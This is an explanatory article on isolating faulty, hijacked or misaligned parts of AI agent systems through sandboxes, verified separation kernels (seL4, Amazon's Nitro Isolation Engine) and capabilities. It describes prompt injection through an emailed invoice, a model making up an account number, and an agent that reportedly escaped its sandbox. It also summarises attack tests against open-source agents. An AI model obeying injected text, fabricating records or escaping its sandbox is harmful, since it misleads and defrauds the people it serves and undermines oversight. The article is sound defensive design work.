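# Isolating faulty or misaligned parts of AI agent systems: what verified separation and capabilities can guarantee

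## AI agents, their parts, and what isolation is meant to contain

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Agents now write and run software, answer email, browse the web and handle payments. Each is made of parts that run separately (model sessions, tools, services and often other agents), and any part can fail. Isolation means arranging the system so that a failing part can damage only a small, known portion of the rest.

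Operating systems have kept programs apart since the days of time-sharing, long before language models, and computer scientists have since proved mathematically that certain kernels keep their programs separate. An agent adds an unusual component to this structure, a language model, which receives both instructions and data as text through one channel. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model how it will respond to new text.

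### One tool call from start to finish

For example, a company might use AI agents to help pay its suppliers. Suppliers email their invoices to an accounts address, and an agent called the reader opens them and records who is requesting payment, the amount, and the account to pay.

The model in an AI agent takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The surrounding program, called the scaffold here and the harness in many papers, does everything else. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of coding tasks under one harness and 12% under another.

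Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied open-source agents that run on a user's own machine, and reduce the scaffold's work to a loop. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
messages = [system prompt, incoming event]
repeat, up to a fixed number of steps:
    x = model(messages)
    append x to messages
    if x is a tool call:
        run the tool and append its result to messages
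    if the task is finished: stop
```

According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), mainstream agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw share this structure in outline.

When an invoice arrives, the reader's scaffold builds the first two entries of the list, the system prompt and the event, which here is the email. The system prompt contains the agent's role, its standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and anything kept from earlier sessions. The model runs once over the list and outputs a short structured text naming a tool, such as `open_attachment`, and an argument, the message number. Nothing in the outside world has changed yet. The scaffold parses the text, looks up the tool, may check a permission rule (run it, refuse it or ask a person first), and only then starts the tool.

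A tool is an ordinary program. This one logs in to the mail server with a credential, and the server checks only that credential, not the model or prompt behind the request. The tool returns the text of the attachment, the scaffold appends it to the list, and the model runs again over the longer list. The same sequence now contains the company's instructions and a stranger's words, and Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably keep the two apart.

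Designers can choose where to keep an agent's credentials. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service that kept everything in one container, so code written by the model ran next to the access tokens. Anthropic then moved the tokens for custom tools into a vault. A proxy fetches the right token and makes the outside call, so neither the scaffold nor the sandbox ever holds it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent's machine holds a placeholder and an outside proxy swaps in the real secret, for named destinations only. Both designs keep the secret from leaking, but the agent can still ask the proxy to do something foolish.

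Some tools start other agents. The tool set in *Agents' Last Exam* includes commands to spawn, list, wait for and terminate sub-agents. A parent agent uses a sub-agent much like any other tool, sending it text and getting text back. The three agents in the invoice system form a pipeline, a fixed chain in which each agent's output becomes the next one's input.

| Agent | Takes in | Can reach | Credentials |
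|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Emailed invoices, from anyone who knows the address | The accounts mailbox; a program that extracts text from PDFs | Mailbox, read only |
| Planner | Invoice records from the reader; instructions from an accounts clerk | The order database and the supplier register | Both, read only |
| Payer | Payment requests from the planner | The bank's payment service; the payment ledger | Bank; ledger, read and write |

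The reader, planner and payer all run under one scaffold and send their contexts to the same model provider. The reader cannot reach the bank, and the payer never sees an email. A stranger's email can still affect the company's money through the reader's record and the planner's request, and the company deliberately set up every connection along that route.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the company pays £40,000 into the wrong account because the reader's record contained the wrong number. The cause could be a bug, such as the PDF program mishandling a two-column layout and picking up digits from the wrong line. It could be prompt injection, where the invoice contains a sentence addressed to any AI system processing it that gives a "corrected" account number, and the model treats this text as an instruction when it should only read it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this agent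 hijacking. Or the model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim, or uses means, that its operator did not intend. This could cause the error without an attack or broken code. For example, if training had rewarded complete records and the invoice lacked an account number, the model could have made up a plausible one.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes similar distinctions. It sets aside the flaws that agents share with all software, then lists three other risks: attacks through hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that are uncompromised but still behave dangerously, for instance by gaming their specification. A backdoored model counts as misaligned in the sense above because it pursues an aim its operator never set, even though someone else put that aim there.

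An investigator might separate these causes afterwards, but doing so between a model's output and a tool's start is mostly hopeless, since the false record can look the same in all three cases. Isolation is meant to work without that diagnosis. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents, calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues likewise treat the model as wholly untrusted. They compare it to the user of an operating system, whom a phishing email may fool without the system's own protections failing. They want a guarantee that the reader cannot use the bank credential, whatever text the model emits. Such a guarantee covers buggy, hijacked and misaligned outputs, and nobody has to estimate how likely each is.

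The designer therefore has to assume that an agent will look for gaps in the isolation. A bug runs into gaps by accident, but a hijacked or misaligned agent may search for them, as an OpenAI system did in 2026 when, by Prasakis's account, it found and chained several flaws to get out of its sandbox. The cause of a failure also matters in one respect. A bug in the PDF program is confined to the reader, but one misaligned model behind all three agents could fail in all three at once, and the design could then no longer rely on the planner to catch the reader's errors.

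### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox is an environment that limits what code running in it can read, change or contact. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to access files and the network.

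The lightest kind of sandbox is a restricted process, a normal program on the host that the kernel blocks from using certain system calls or file paths. It suits agents because their tool runs are often very short. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool of this kind, is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because heavier methods can take longer to start than a 50-millisecond script takes to run. However, the program can still attack the kernel that enforces its restrictions. The documentation of gVisor, a heavier open-source sandbox, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise".

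A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs, and limits the resources the group can use. Containers still share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, according to *Tracekit Box*. Administrators can filter system calls for containers too, but Google Cloud points out that a filter helps little when the flaw is in a call the application needs.

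gVisor itself is a user-space kernel. It intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls and answers them from its own reimplementation of Linux, which runs as an ordinary, tightly restricted program on the host. It never passes a call straight through, though it makes a limited set of its own. To break out, an attacker needs a flaw in gVisor and another in the host kernel, and the two share no code. On the other hand, any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt is missing.

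A virtual machine runs its own kernel and shares with the host only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware up. It needs extra memory and takes longer to start, though stripped-down "microVMs" such as Firecracker reduce both problems. The last option is a separate computer, which shares no kernel or processor with the machine it protects, only a network and the services reached through it. From a user's laptop, a hosted agent sandbox looks like a separate computer, but on the provider's side many of these sandboxes are microVMs, probably on hardware that other customers also use.

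The order is a rough guide to strength. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs, but declines to say that macOS's built-in process restrictions are too until someone specifies a threat model for the comparison. By his count, most sandboxes for agents, including those built into the big companies' coding tools, are at the lighter end or rely on a language runtime. In his informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, a third of whom worked in security, only 26 ran a sandbox.

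Even with a strong sandbox, someone has to decide what to put inside it. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program gets whatever the sandbox has access to. If the payer runs in a virtual machine with its bank credential, it can still pay anyone the bank will pay. Gertler and colleagues call this kind of problem a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. They distinguish it from a sandbox failure, where the process escapes and approval rules can no longer constrain it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a related distinction when it rates isolation on three axes: which tools the model has, how well the host is protected, and what the network lets through. A virtual machine improves only the host's protection.

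The best evidence on this comes from Pirch and colleagues, who ran sixteen attack scenarios against four open-source agents, mostly in their recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. All sixteen attacks worked against OpenClaw, which does not sandbox by default. NemoClaw, which runs a whole OpenClaw agent in a locked-down container, stopped four of the five attacks aimed at the host and the agent's own files. But it stopped none of the five that crossed from one user or add-on to another within the agent, because everything inside still shared one context. When they tried two other models on one of the agents, most attacks still worked. These were young projects in May 2026, so the scores will have dated. But isolating an agent from its host does not isolate its users and add-ons from each other, and more mature code will not fix that without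 a change in design.

### The trusted computing base

Every sandbox depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security property to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because a part belongs to the base if its failure would break the property, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

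The base depends on the property being guaranteed. If the property is "the reader cannot use the bank credential" and the three agents run in containers on one machine, the base contains the processor, the host kernel, the container software and its configuration, the scaffold, and whatever stores the credential. It does not contain the reader's model, which the isolation was meant to remove from the base.

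Whether "the company pays only what it owes" holds depends on what the reader extracted, how the planner matched it and what the payer did with the request. All three model sessions are therefore in the base, and a stronger sandbox does not remove them. A check outside the models might remove them in part. If the payment tool refused any account missing from the supplier register, no model output could send money to a stranger, but a model could still overpay a real supplier.

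Designers also have to keep the base out of the component's reach. Many agents can edit their own code and configuration, which is useful for repairs. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) therefore recommend placing credentials and the program that decides on permissions outside the agent's sandbox. A smaller base is easier to check, and a few kernels are small enough for a machine-checked proof. But Pirch and colleagues warn that moving code out of an agent's core only moves the complexity unless the code also ends up with fewer privileges.

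### Five boundaries

If one wall around an agent is not enough, the next thing to settle is where the others should go. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey from July 2026, sort the research by five boundaries. All of them occur in the invoice pipeline:

- User–agent: the clerk's messages to the planner should remain requests, and should not rewrite its standing rules.
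- Agent–tool: what the PDF program returns, and how it describes itself, should inform the reader without steering it.
- Agent–execution: the payer's output is text until the scaffold turns it into a bank transfer, and something should be able to stop it in between.
- Agent–agent: the reader's record should reach the planner as a limited contribution, which the planner has reason to doubt.
- System–environment: the emailed invoice should stay an observation about the world, however it is worded.

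Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract, Γ = (T, A, C, S), which specifies how far to trust what crosses, what authority it carries, which operations it may trigger and what stored state it may change. Crossing a boundary is a violation only if it exceeds the contract. They assign each failure to the first boundary violated and treat later violations as propagation. A hostile invoice that leads to a wrong payment is therefore assigned to the system–environment boundary, although the payment was made at the agent–execution boundary. They admit that the rule takes some judgement. The invoice reached the reader through a mail tool, so one could also argue for the agent–tool boundary.

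Research has covered the five boundaries unevenly. The survey finds fairly mature benchmarks for attacks at the user–agent and system–environment boundaries, but less systematic work on controlling execution, isolating agents from one another, and failures that cross several boundaries. Benchmarks only measure how often a defence fails, and a written contract needs a separate mechanism to enforce it. The question for each boundary is therefore which properties a mechanism outside the model can guarantee regardless of the model's output, and which still depend on the model interpreting text as its operator would.

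## Separation: what a verified kernel or hypervisor proves

One such property is separation, which means that components affect one another only through declared connections. Rushby (1981) proposed it in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, when researchers were struggling to verify large kernels that enforced military secrecy rules for many users at once. He suggested designing a secure system as if each component ran on its own machine, with wires only between machines that needed to communicate. Trusted programs on some machines would apply the secrecy rules to whatever passed through them. A separation kernel would then run all the components on one processor and would only have to make them behave as they would on separate machines.

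For the invoice pipeline, this picture has three computers, with one cable from the reader to the planner and another from the planner to the payer. Someone who takes over the reader can send the planner any message the cable will carry, but cannot read or overwrite the payer's memory, because no cable connects the reader to the payer. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, turned this picture into a proof method. The verifier must show that what each user of the shared machine sees could have come from a machine dedicated to that user.

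Separation covers every route by which one program can influence another, including routes that nobody thought of as access. Access control is narrower. An access-control system records who may read or write what and checks each request against that record, but one program can still learn about another without opening its files. For example, if two programs share a disk, either can infer from a "disk full" error that the other has been saving data.

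Sandboxing does not amount to separation either, since one sandbox may hold several components that freely affect each other, as NemoClaw's container did.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer put the idea into mathematics in 1982. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, distinguishes a model, which describes what a system does, from a policy, which sets out what the system is required to do. Their model is a state machine. It starts in a fixed state, the parties' actions move it from state to state, and each party sees certain outputs. The simplest policy is that party u does not interfere with party v:

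```
for every sequence of actions a:
    output(v, run(a)) = output(v, run(purge(u, a)))
```

Here `run(a)` is the state the machine reaches after the actions in `a`, and `purge(u, a)` is `a` with all of u's actions deleted. If the equation always holds, v sees the same outputs whether or not u did anything.

Suppose the reader and the payer share a toy machine with one operation, `new`, which creates a private file and returns its number. Neither can open the other's files, so access control is perfect. The machine could number files from one shared counter or from a separate counter for each party.

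| Actions | Payer's output, shared counter | Payer's output, separate counters |
|---|---|---|
| Reader does `new`, then payer does `new` | 2 | 1 |
| Payer does `new` (reader's action deleted) | 1 | 1 |

The two rows differ with the shared counter, so the reader interferes with the payer, and the payer can work out how many files the reader has made. The rows agree with separate counters, but comparing them doesn't cover the infinitely many longer sequences, so a proof uses facts about single steps. The reader's `new` never changes the payer's counter, and the payer's output depends only on that counter. By induction, deleting the reader's actions from a sequence of any length doesn't change the payer's output.

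Many modern proofs use a version that compares states instead of deleting actions. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with two machines, each with a public and a private register. An observer sees only the public registers, which match, so the machines look the same. Now both run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds a certain value. If the private values differ, the public registers may now differ too, and the observer has learned something private. Writing `s ~ t` for "s and t look the same to the observer", the condition to prove for every possible step is:

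```
if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)
```

The 1982 equation is too strict for a pipeline. Deleting the reader's actions would also delete its invoice records, which would change the planner's requests and the payer's behavior, even though all the information passed along permitted connections. Intransitive noninterference handles this by deleting an action only if no chain of later actions along permitted connections leads from it to the observer. Under that policy, the reader can affect the payer through the planner but by no other route.

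Noninterference can express both secrecy and protection from tampering. If the payer does not interfere with the reader, the reader cannot learn the payer's secrets, which is confidentiality. If the reader does not interfere with the payer, the reader cannot alter what the payer does, which is integrity. Verifiers usually prove integrity in a simpler form:

```
if a step by u changes object x, the policy allows u to write to x
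```

Confidentiality is harder to prove than integrity, and much harder to test for, because detecting a leak requires comparing two runs of the system that differ in the secret, while an unauthorised change is visible in a single run.

### seL4's chain of proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the little that must run with full control of the hardware. It has about 10,000 lines of code, against some 20 million in Linux, according to Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, each in its own address space. seL4 can also act as a hypervisor and run a whole Linux system in a virtual machine.

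The chain starts from a specification, a mathematical description of what every kernel operation does. In 2009 seL4's developers finished proving that the C code refines this specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification allows. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), define refinement as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

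```
for every starting state s and sequence of transitions a:
    execution(code, s, a) ⊆ execution(specification, s, a)
```

Each side is the set of observable states that could result. The specification contains no buffer overflows or injected code, so the proof rules them out of the C code.

The processor runs the compiler's output, however, and compilers have bugs. A malicious compiler could also insert a back door into a kernel whose source code is correct. seL4's developers therefore check the compiled binary too. As Heiser explains, one tool translates the binary into a simple graph language, another translates the C code into the same language, and automatic solvers compare the two piece by piece. If every pair matches, the binary does what the C code does. This proof and the proof about the C code use the same mathematical interpretation of that code, so the result doesn't depend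 on whether the compiler's developers understood C the same way.

The security proofs are about the specification, which is far simpler to reason about than the C code. Murray and colleagues proved confidentiality for the specification and relied on refinement to extend the result to the code. Refinement does not preserve every form of confidentiality. If a specification lets an operation return any number, code that always returns another program's PIN satisfies the specification and still leaks the PIN. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a form of intransitive noninterference that refinement preserves.

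The kernel's record since then supports the proofs and shows their limits. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code and the parts that rely on hardware assumptions. They also found defects in mature unverified configurations, such as the multicore version.

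### What seL4 guarantees, and how to configure it

Murray and colleagues assume that all code outside the kernel is malicious and working together. The attacker knows the kernel's code and the system's configuration, and can run any instructions and attempt any kernel call. It lacks only the contents of the partitions it is trying to spy on. A partition is a group of programs that the kernel treats as one party. These assumptions suit agents well because the proof doesn't depend on what a model will output.

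Against this attacker, seL4's developers proved three properties:

- **Integrity:** a program can change only data that it has explicit authority to change. seL4 represents authority by capabilities, which are references held by the kernel that name an object and grant rights to it. A companion result, authority confinement, shows that in a suitable configuration no program's authority grows.
- **Availability:** a program cannot block another's authorised use of a resource. For memory this follows from integrity, as the seL4 blog microkerneldude (2021) points out, because a program with no authority over a piece of memory cannot take it away. Heiser cautions that the availability proof does not yet cover timeliness.
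- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot read or infer another's data without authority. The integrity proof already limits who can read which memory, but blocking reads does not stop every leak, as the toy machine's shared counter illustrates. This property therefore needed its own proof.

All three hold only if the system is configured correctly. When seL4 starts, it gives complete authority to one initial program. That program creates the partitions, gives each its share of authority, sets up the connections between them and then destroys itself. The confidentiality theorem applies only from that point on, and only to configurations that leave out several ordinary features.

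Partitions cannot send each other messages in seL4's usual way, in which the sender waits until the receiver is ready, because the wait reveals something about the receiver to the sender. Instead, they have to use shared memory that only one side can write to, or notifications that never make the sender wait. They also cannot pass capabilities to each other or receive interrupts from devices, so a driver has to keep checking its device for new events.

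Partitions take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. If the kernel gave an idle partition's turn to another partition, the one receiving it could tell that the other was idle. Until 2026, developers had to compile one schedule into the kernel for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, verified a version that can switch between several schedules, for example a slow one for starting virtual machines and a faster one for normal operation.

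Murray and colleagues give an example with two partitions that would fit the reader and the planner. The reader writes its invoice record to a page of its own memory, which the planner can read but not write to, and then sends a notification. Information flows only from the reader to the planner. This protects the planner's data, but it also prevents the reader from detecting whether the planner has read the record, so the designer needs another way to determine when the reader may overwrite the page.

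Which properties have been proved depends on the processor. In August 2026 Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, where it had already proved functional correctness and integrity. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* also lists all three proofs for one 32-bit Arm board and for 64-bit RISC-V. For x64, the architecture of most PCs and many servers, it lists functional correctness but no security proof, so a company that installs seL4 on an ordinary x64 server gets a verified kernel without a proof of separation. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes verification of a multicore version as still under way.

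### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's cloud service rents out virtual machines, and unrelated customers may share a server. Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor has kept their virtual machines apart. It also contains business logic and device drivers, and Amazon did not design it for verification. For servers with its Graviton5 processor, Amazon moved the isolation logic into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. These servers became generally available in June 2026. InfoQ (2026) describes them as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation in the hypervisor.

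The engine is a separation kernel in Rushby's sense and runs beneath the hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it no longer has direct access to their contents. It must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a customer's virtual machine, and the engine checks the request before acting.

The engine separates virtual machines mainly through a set of address tables. An operating system in a virtual machine manages what looks to it like physical memory, and the processor translates those addresses a second time to find the real location. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine controls the tables for this second translation. If a page of real memory appears in only one machine's table, no other virtual machine has an address for it. A bug in the hypervisor, which runs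 above the engine, cannot change that, so the hypervisor is outside the trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity. The hypervisor can still stop running a machine, so it remains in the trusted computing base for availability, which Amazon has not proved.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the verification in 2026, report three kinds of result, all checked in Isabelle/HOL.

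Functional correctness means that an operation does what its specification requires and always finishes without a runtime error. Amazon Science gives the example of a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running. The specification requires the engine to return the error `AlreadyOn` and to leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement matters because an operation could return the right error and still alter another customer's memory.

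Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other machine unchanged.

Confidentiality is the state-comparing form of noninterference, with an exception. Two states that look the same to an observer must still look the same after each step, "up to permitted declassification flows". Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information, and some of it is unavoidable. A virtual machine that asks the hypervisor for something has to reveal what it is asking for. A simple way to write a condition of this kind is:

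```
if s ~ t and released(s) = released(t), then step(s) ~ step(t)
```

Here `released` is whatever the policy allows out at that step, and the observer may learn that and nothing more. The protection therefore depends on what the policy releases. If it released a machine's entire memory, the theorem would still be true but would protect nothing. The protection also depends on how the model defines the observer, because the theorem covers only what that observer can see. Chong and colleagues call their definition of the observer expansive.

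The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's December 2025 announcement referred to correctness for all operations, but Chong and colleagues give a narrower list. It includes the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management for guests, various utility calls, and part of the handling of aborts (faults that occur when a machine attempts an access the processor cannot complete). It does not yet include the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to virtual machines.

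In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi claims assured isolation for any sequence of events "covered by the verification", and describes that coverage as starting, running and shutting down a machine. Amazon's proofs are therefore further along for a machine's memory and processors than for its devices. Saidi also writes that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, outsiders mostly have to rely on Amazon's own account of what it proved, whereas anyone can download seL4 and check its proofs.

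### Hard cases for the assumptions

A proof about software always depends on assumptions about what the software runs on and interacts with. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes seL4's assumptions in detail, and most of them have a counterpart in Amazon's system. For each assumption, a hard case shows how isolation could fail even if the proofs contain no errors.

The proofs describe a mathematical model of the processor, and a real processor can differ from it. To save time, processors keep recent address translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer. If the kernel moves a page of memory from the reader to the payer but the old translation stays in the buffer, the reader can still reach the page. seL4's proofs leave the buffer out of the model and assume that the kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, manages it correctly. The developers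 have reviewed that code by hand, but nobody has verified it. The Nitro proofs also depend on a specification of the processor, in this case the Graviton5, according to NW Quantum's *Isabelle/HOL*. seL4's model leaves out timing differences too. On Nitro, AWS handles these partly by giving many machines their own processor cores, as AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes.

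The two systems differ most over the compiler. Where seL4 has a binary proof, an error introduced by a faulty or malicious compiler would make the check of the compiled code fail. Amazon assumes that the Rust compiler is correct. It proved that the engine always erases memory before giving it to another customer. But compilers remove instructions that seem to have no effect, and one that wrongly removed the erasing step would leave the old customer's data in place, even though the proof about the source code would still be valid. Amazon also tests the engine, and tests of the compiled program might catch such an error.

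seL4's proofs assume the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state, so they don't cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. If this code wrongly recorded part of the kernel's own memory as free, the kernel could later give that memory to a program, and the theorems would not apply because their starting assumption was false. A common safeguard is to check that nobody has altered the boot software. Amazon does this, and takes a server out of service if the check fails. But unaltered boot software can still have bugs. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* acknowledges this and says Amazon has applied formal methods to boot code for that reason.

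Devices are the most practical difficulty for agents, because nearly all agents need a network. Many network cards use direct memory access, so they read and write memory without going through the processor's protections. If the reader controlled such a card, a hijacked reader could use it to overwrite the payer's memory, and the kernel could not stop it. The seL4 proofs therefore assume either that there are no such devices or that their drivers work correctly. Some hardware can restrict a device's access to memory, but none of seL4's verified configurations accounts for it. A designer can keep the card out of a hijacked model's reach by moving the driver from the reader into its own partition, but the driver then becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs its own verification. On Nitro, the engine is meant to control access to devices, but Amazon has not yet proved that it does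 so correctly.

In the last case, the kernel, compiler and hardware all work correctly, but the configuration is wrong. Suppose an engineer debugging the pipeline creates a page of memory that the reader and the payer can both write to, and forgets to remove it. The kernel will enforce this configuration as written. The theorem takes its list of permitted connections from the configuration, so the leftover page counts as permitted, and a hijacked reader can use it to send data straight to the payer without contradicting anything seL4's developers proved. June Andronick, who has worked on the proofs from early on, warns users about this kind of mistake in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, rejecting the inference from "my system is built on a verified seL4 configuration" to "my system enforces isolation".

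Tools can remove part of this risk. With seL4's Microkit, a developer lists the components and connections in a short file, and software turns the list into the hundreds or thousands of kernel objects that even a small system needs. Heiser describes proofs that the running system matches the file, though in his 2025 revision they were incomplete and concerned an older version of the Microkit. Such proofs would reveal a connection that the tools added by mistake, but not the engineer's page if the engineer had put it in the file. Somebody still has to check the file against what the company intended, though this is much easier than reading a kernel.

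Amazon's customers face the same problem one level up. The engine keeps two virtual machines apart, but it has no information about whether their owner gave both the password to the same database.

### What the theorems would establish about the reader and the payer

Neither theorem helps the invoice pipeline as the company built it, because all three agents run under one scaffold, which a kernel or hypervisor treats as a single component. The company would first have to split the scaffold and run each agent's part in its own partition or virtual machine.

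Suppose it does this on seL4, on a processor with all three security proofs. It declares one-way connections from the reader to the planner and from the planner to the payer, and no others. If the assumptions about hardware, boot code and devices hold, then for any code whatever in the three partitions:

- No action by the reader changes the payer's memory or kernel objects.
- Nothing the reader can observe, timing aside, depends on the payer's private data, including the bank credential.
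- The reader can influence the payer only through what the planner does.

The second guarantee holds even if all three agents run the same misaligned model and cooperate, since no connection leads back to the reader. It would be weaker if the payer sent receipts to the planner and the planner sent acknowledgements to the reader. That would create a permitted path from the payer to the reader, and the credential would be safe only if the planner never passed it on.

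A working pipeline already has such a path, because the reader and the payer both exchange messages with the same model provider over a network. The company has to declare those connections too. The second guarantee then becomes that information about the credential can reach the reader only through the declared connections and whatever is at the other end of them. The third guarantee also weakens, because the reader could now influence the payer through the provider as well as through the planner.

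On a Graviton5 server, with the reader and the payer in separate virtual machines, Amazon's theorems would support a similar but narrower statement. For the operations that the proofs cover:

- An operation on the reader's machine leaves the private state of the payer's machine unchanged.
- An observer of the kind defined in the model, watching from outside the payer's machine, learns nothing about its private state from any step except what a permitted declassification flow releases.

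These statements do not cover messages the machines send each other over the network. If Amazon's systems place the two machines on different servers, the separation is physical and the theorems about shared hardware are not needed.

On either system, the company could say that a hijacked reader cannot copy the bank credential out of the payer's memory. But the reader could still cause a payment, because a false account number would travel over connections the company itself declared.

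## Capabilities: authority that is handed over explicitly

The damage a false account number can do depends on the payer's authority at the bank. So far the payer has held a credential that lets it pay anyone the bank will pay. Capabilities, the references that seL4 uses to name objects and grant rights to them, can limit this authority. A program cannot forge a capability, and in a pure capability system it can do nothing to an object without one.

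Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a paper about machines that run many people's programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as reading it but not writing to it. The program refers to the object by the capability's position in the list. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, noted that a program in such a system can't even name an object it has no access to.

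seL4 works this way. A program that wants to send a message gives the kernel a number, and the kernel looks the number up in tables that programs can change only through further kernel calls. If the entry there includes the right to send, the operation goes ahead. As Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone explain in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, a thread has no authority beyond its capabilities. Copying the number to another program transfers nothing, because the kernel looks up each program's numbers in that program's own tables.

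### Access-control lists, Linux flags and API keys

Most operating systems instead keep an access-control list with each resource, recording who may do what to it. In a table with a row for each program, a column for each resource and the permitted actions in the cells, an access-control list is a column and a capability list is a row. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reject the conclusion, drawn by many computer scientists, that the two store the same information in different ways. They argue that a fixed table leaves out how programs select their rights and how the rights change.

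With an access-control list, a program names a resource by a string, such as a file path, and the system separately checks who is asking. With capabilities, anyone who asks a program to act on an object gives the program the right to that object in the same step. Access-control lists also have to name the parties they admit. These names are hard to keep current when parties come and go, so in practice the parties are user accounts. A capability system can treat every running instance of a program as a separate party with its own rights, which suits agents that keep starting and stopping sub-agents.

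Linux uses the term "capabilities" differently, for flags that give a process broad powers. For example, `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. The set of flags is fixed, so no flag can refer to one particular file.

An API key, the secret string that a program sends to an online service with each request, is closer to a physical key than to an object capability. The caller chooses a key, separately names what to use it on, and can give a copy to anyone. The key often covers a whole account. Miller and colleagues treat "capabilities as keys" as a different model from the object capabilities of seL4 and its predecessors, where the system controls which programs can pass references to which others.

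In AI, "capability" usually means something a model can do, which is unrelated to the meaning used here. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses the word in a third sense, for labels attached to data.

### Ambient and least authority

Authority is ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it supplies only the file's name, and the kernel checks whether the user running the program has permission. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two ordinary commands that copy one file to another:

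```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, the shell passes two strings to `cp`, which has to open the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all the user's files. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are very close to capabilities. `cat` needs no other authority to do this job, but Unix still gives it the user's full authority.

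A model's tool call is like the first command. The model outputs text, so it can only name a file, an account or a recipient, and the tool that receives the name needs authority over everything the model might name. The call would be more like the second command if, before starting the tool, the scaffold turned the name into a specific right and refused the call if the session had no such right.

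Under the principle of least authority, each program should have only the authority its job requires. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. The reader has no permission at the bank, but it has some authority over payments because the planner acts on its records. A designer who checks only the list of permissions will therefore underestimate what a hijacked reader could cause.

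### Delegation, attenuation and revocation

A program delegates a right by sending a capability in a message. To let the payer write to the ledger, for example, a supervising program needs a capability to the ledger, which it sends, and another to the payer, because messages travel only over capabilities. It cannot give the right to a program to which it holds no capability.

Attenuation means passing on a weaker right than one's own. An seL4 program that grants a capability can specify a mask, and the kernel gives the recipient only the rights that appear in both:

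```
new rights = old rights ∩ mask
```

A copy of a capability can never include a right that the original lacked. But the kernel recognises only a few basic rights, such as reading and writing, so finer limits need a program between the client and the resource. Heiser gives the example of a security monitor that holds the real capability to a file. The client receives a capability to the monitor and uses it as if it were a capability to the file, and the monitor carries out only valid requests.

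An intermediary can also make a right revocable. Redell's thesis was about the conflict between letting programs pass rights on freely and taking the rights back later. Miller and Shapiro present a slightly simplified form of his solution, called a caretaker. In outline:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    forwarder: pass each message to target, if target is set
    revoker:   when called, clear target
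    return forwarder, revoker
```

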